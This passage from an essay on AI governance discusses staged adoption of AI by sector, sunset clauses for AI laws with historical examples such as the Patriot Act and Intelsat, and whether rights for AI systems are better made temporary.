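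The exact figures deserve little weight because the chance of disaster is loosely based on a survey of AI experts and the sizes of the damage are assumptions. The model also assumes that society learns just as much about the danger however few sectors use the technology. This is wrong for systems whose errors appear mainly in use. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest studying small trials, but warn that early use could also increase the risk.

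The order in which sectors adopt AI also matters. AI-generated disinformation might be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy, so the market could adopt AI early in sectors that should adopt it last. A uniform tax can slow adoption but can't change the order. A tax that varied by sector could, but regulators would need to know a great deal about each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler rule can improve on no regulation. It lets sectors with little potential for harm decide when to adopt AI, and makes the most dangerous ones wait until the technology has proved fairly safe. Under this rule, a government could let AI schedule hospital appointments long before it let AI command riot police.

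### Laws that lapse unless someone renews them

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. Forethought recommends such clauses for major new laws and institutions concerning AI. It adds that the limit could be an amount of computation instead of a number of years, so that a law would expire sooner if AI sped up events. Its best example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. The members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary initial terms made it easier for other countries to join an American-led project.

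A sunset clause makes a programme easier to end because its supporters, rather than its opponents, need everyone's agreement. Suppose passing a law takes the agreement of two chambers and a president, and each is equally likely to want or oppose an AI surveillance programme. If they decide independently, all three will agree to repeal a permanent programme only one time in eight, but a programme that expires unless all three renew it will end seven times in eight.

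Legislatures often renew powers that are due to expire. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, and set 16 of its sections to expire in 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Britain passed a temporary terrorism law in 1974, kept renewing or replacing it for 25 years, and then passed a permanent one. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran since 1979, which suggests that an end date limits a power least when the person who benefits from it also decides whether to renew it.

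End dates have still mattered when people had changed their minds. One of the two remaining Patriot Act sections was the legal basis for collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended bulk collection in 2015, when that section was about to expire. In 2020 the two chambers couldn't agree on another renewal, and the section lapsed. A law that let independent counsels investigate senior officials lapsed in 1999, after both parties came to dislike it.

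These are well-known American and British examples, so they can't show how often sunset clauses work. They do suggest that an end date gives opponents a chance to block renewal, but someone still has to oppose it. Its usefulness also depends on the other features of the transition. If a welfare agency's AI contract expires after the last caseworker has left, the legislature will almost certainly renew it, because otherwise nobody would receive benefits. An end date is much more useful if the agency must show, a year beforehand, that it could pay claims some other way.

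### Whether easy reversal endangers good changes

If it is easy to undo bad changes, it may also be easy to undo good ones. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 even though polls found that most Americans wanted to keep it. Few people would want the right to vote to expire every 19 years unless a legislature renewed it. Making everything easy to reverse would also discourage people from adapting, for example by training for a new career under a law that might no longer be in force next year.

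One option is to protect the changes that let people correct other changes. A wider franchise gives more people a say in repealing bad laws, while an automated police force under one commander could take that say away. A country can therefore make elections and independent courts hard to abolish and AI surveillance easy to abolish without contradicting itself. Germany's 1949 constitution makes a roughly similar distinction. Parliament can repeal ordinary laws by a simple majority but may not abolish democracy, even by amending the constitution.

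This answer doesn't cover every right. People would want protection from torture even if it did nothing to improve later decisions. A better reason to make that protection permanent is that losing it, even for a year, would do harm that restoring it couldn't repair. The same reasoning counts against permanently protecting a government's contract with an AI company, because a government that ended the contract by mistake could sign another or pay compensation.

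Neither principle settles every dispute, and people who gain from a change will often claim a right to keep it. An AI company might argue that limits on how much computing power it can own violate its property rights. Courts would have to decide whether the claim protected the public's ability to change course or only the company's position.

Decisions about rights for AI systems are harder still. Forethought suggests making early ones explicitly temporary, because nobody yet has the wisdom to get them right. But letting protections lapse could do irreparable harm if AI systems can suffer, and a permanent right to own property could transfer a great deal of wealth to them that people might never get back, even if they can't. A legislature could make protection against cruelty hard to repeal and put an early end date on any right to own property.
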